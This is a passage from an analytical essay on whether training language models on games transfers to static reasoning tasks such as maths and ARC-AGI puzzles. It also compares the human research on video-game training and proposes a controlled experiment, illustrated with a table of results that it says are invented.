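*SPIRAL* reports that performance collapsed in a run against an opponent that moves at random. This is a weaker control because better play still wins more often against such an opponent, so the rewards contain some information about which moves are good.

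### Longer reasoning and other kinds of practice

Games might also teach a model to write out more of its reasoning. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the hints and the request to name the worst move both led to longer answers and higher scores. In the SPIRAL experiments, a model trained without a correction for the two players' different chances of winning stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. But *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* reports that longer reasoning traces alone did not produce its gains.

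Game training in GlyphBench may have raised Reasoning Gym scores partly by helping the model reach answers in fewer tokens. The untrained model solved 21% of the problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens and 56% with a limit of 32,000, so it often seems to have run out of tokens at the lower limit. Training added 9.2 points at 8,000 tokens and 7.4 points at 32,000. Shorter reasoning may explain some of the gain, but a large gain remained even when the model had plenty of tokens.

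Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained one copy of the model on 100 maths problems and another on 100 coding problems. The maths copy gained 6.3 points on Reasoning Gym and the coding copy gained 2.9, compared with 7.4 for the copy trained on games. The lead over maths is small, and each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might reverse the order. The maths training also repeated the same 100 problems, while the games kept producing new situations. Maths with equally varied problems might have done better than games.

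Training on static puzzles can also improve a model's maths. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on puzzles that require satisfying a set of constraints. The share of hard olympiad problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Since these puzzles involve no interaction, acting in an environment is probably not what makes games useful for maths.

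All these explanations are compatible with transfer as defined above, because a model that learns from poker to work through cases, or to finish its answers properly, has learned something that helps elsewhere. But these skills are very different from discovering how an unfamiliar environment works. The games in these studies generally come with their rules or are widely known, so none of the studies tests whether practice at discovering hidden rules and goals helps with static tasks.

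### ARC-AGI-2 scores and ARC-AGI-3 scores

Training models on static tasks and then testing them on unfamiliar games would show whether skill also transfers in that direction. GlyphBench came close, training one copy of a model on maths and another on code, but it compared the copies on Reasoning Gym rather than on the games. The best available evidence comes from frontier models, which were trained heavily on maths and coding before they were tested on ARC-AGI-3.

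*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of results up to February 2026, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on the same benchmark and 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1. When ARC-AGI-3 launched a month later, Opus 4.6 had the top score, at 0.5%. Skill at static grid puzzles was not enough to do well at the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 under the test conditions of the time.

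Some of those conditions had little to do with learning rules. Unlike a static task, which fits in one prompt, a game may last hundreds of moves, so a model's score also depends on what the harness preserves from earlier moves. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense its history, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled. With a better memory, Opus 4.6 might have carried more of its skill at static puzzles over to the games, as its success on one game with the Duke University harness suggests.

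The survey presents a drop in scores across the three ARC-AGI benchmarks as evidence of a basic limit on AI reasoning, but the scores come from different systems. Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while StochasticGoose scored 13% on ARC-AGI-3 in the 2025 preview.

The top score on ARC-AGI-3 has since risen to 81.2% in the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter. Across all 2026 models, scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 would probably now correlate, since later models are better at most things. That correlation wouldn't show that either skill had caused the other. ARC-AGI-2 scores had also already reached 84.6% in February, so they had little room to rise alongside those on ARC-AGI-3.

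*lmgame-Bench* shows that a correlation between scores can be misleading. Models that were good at Sokoban also tended to be good at maths and coding, but training a model on Sokoban did not help with school maths and lowered its coding score. The correlations also come from only eight models. Five games and 20 other benchmarks give 100 correlations, and about five of them would pass the usual test of significance by chance.

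### Methods that work on both kinds of task

Many of the best systems for static and interactive tasks use the same basic loop of proposing a solution, checking it and revising it. Vahdati and colleagues identify this as a central theme of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2. For example, the company Poetiq used it with Gemini 3 Pro to reach 54%, at a cost of $30 per task. In a static task, a candidate program $f$ has to satisfy

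$$f(\text{input}_i) = \text{output}_i \quad\text{for every example } i .$$

An agent that writes an executable world model for a game checks it against its recorded moves, much as a static solver checks its solution against the given examples. This similarity helps explain how Frieder could enter agents in both 2026 competitions. But the static solver receives three to five examples, while the game player has to decide which examples to collect, so the modelling loop they share doesn't include exploration.

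Other methods need the examples at the start. Vahdati and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly refining its answer. To play BP35, it would also need a way to decide what to click.

Even when a whole method carries over, it may do so because the people who built it noticed the similarity between the two kinds of task and adapted it. That is useful engineering, but it is evidence about the tasks and the engineers, not about what a model learned from either kind of task.

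### The link to mathematical proofs

ARC Prize connects its benchmark with recent progress in mathematics, including Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The connection is plausible if finding such a proof draws on the same abilities as playing an ARC-AGI-3 game.

Proving theorems has something in common with playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. A system that works with a proof checker, as AlphaProof did, tries a step and revises its plan depending on whether the checker accepts it. It has to select which ideas to test and keep track of which have failed. However, it is given the rules of logic and the statement it has to prove. It can also abandon a failed attempt and start again with no penalty beyond the extra computation, while a wasted move in ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score. Proving theorems therefore exercises planning and some kinds of exploration, but it involves little of the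 goal inference or discovery of hidden rules that the games require.

The timing doesn't settle whether skill carries over, either. Models improved greatly at both types of task in 2026, but they also had more training of many other kinds. Better mathematical reasoning may have helped with the games, rather than the reverse. That would fit ARC Prize's account, which attributes Claude Opus 5's progress to stronger logical reasoning.

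The only controlled evidence comes from much smaller models. In GlyphBench, training on games produced no clear change in competition maths scores, with a 95% interval of −2.5 to +2.2 points. This doesn't refute the idea that games and research proofs draw on shared abilities, because a research proof is very different from a competition problem with a numerical answer. But nobody has yet shown that getting better at games makes a model better at proofs.

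### People who train on video games

Xie and colleagues took inspiration partly from research suggesting that play builds skills people can use elsewhere. The evidence for this in adults seems weak. The psychologists Giovanni Sala, K. Semir Tatlidil and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many studies in *Video Game Training Does Not Enhance Cognitive Ability* (2018). They examined whether more skilled players have higher cognitive ability, whether players do better than non-players on cognitive tests, and whether training on games improves scores. The overall effects were small or absent in all three cases.

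Another analysis from 2018, by Benoit Bediou and colleagues, covered only action games and had more favourable results. People who trained on these games improved by about a third of a standard deviation on tests of perception, attention and other cognitive skills. The difference between regular players and non-players was larger, at about half a standard deviation. As with correlations between AI benchmarks, this larger difference may not all come from skill carrying over, since people with quick perception may enjoy action games and keep playing them.

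The two analyses are easier to reconcile if games mostly improve skills close to the ones they practise. Learning to spot targets quickly in a shooter, for example, could help someone on a laboratory test of attention but not help them solve equations. The language models show a similar pattern, with large gains on grids and scenes of objects and small gains on maths. The comparison is limited because training changes a language model's weights over tens of thousands of games, while people in these experiments usually play for hours or weeks. People also already know how to take a test, so they are more like instruction-trained models than base models.

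### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would use games with hidden rules and goals, and compare several copies of one model. One copy would explore the games. Another would watch recordings of the first copy's moves, in the same order, as the passive agents did in Ostrovski and colleagues' study. Both would earn rewards for answering the same questions about how each game works. Any difference between these two would come from whether the copy chose its own actions. A third copy would also explore and answer the questions, but receive random rewards, and a fourth would only practise the answer format.

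The results on unseen static tasks might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Training | Score on static tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Answer format only | 45% |
| Games with random rewards | 46% |
| Recordings of games | 50% |
| Playing the games | 51% |

Playing the games raises the score by 11 points in this example. Five of these points could come from learning the format and one more from the side effects of training. Another four require informative rewards but not acting, which leaves one point for choosing the actions. A study that compared only the first and last rows would attribute all 11 points to the games.

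The model should already be good at following instructions, and the researchers should repeat the experiment with models from different families. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies whether training on maths carries over to coding and planning, uses both a Qwen and a Gemma model partly for this reason. Each comparison should include several training runs, equal amounts of practice, and results at several limits on answer length. The static tasks should appear both as grids and in words, to detect a model that has only become better at reading grids.

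The same copies could then play new games alongside another copy trained only on static puzzles. This would test transfer from static to interactive tasks, which existing studies have barely tested.

The tests would have to be large. GlyphBench's maths comparison used 183 problems, with four attempts at each, and could measure a change to within about 2.3 points either way. Narrowing that margin to half a point would take roughly 4,000 problems. It would also take more training runs, because the margin doesn't include variation between runs.
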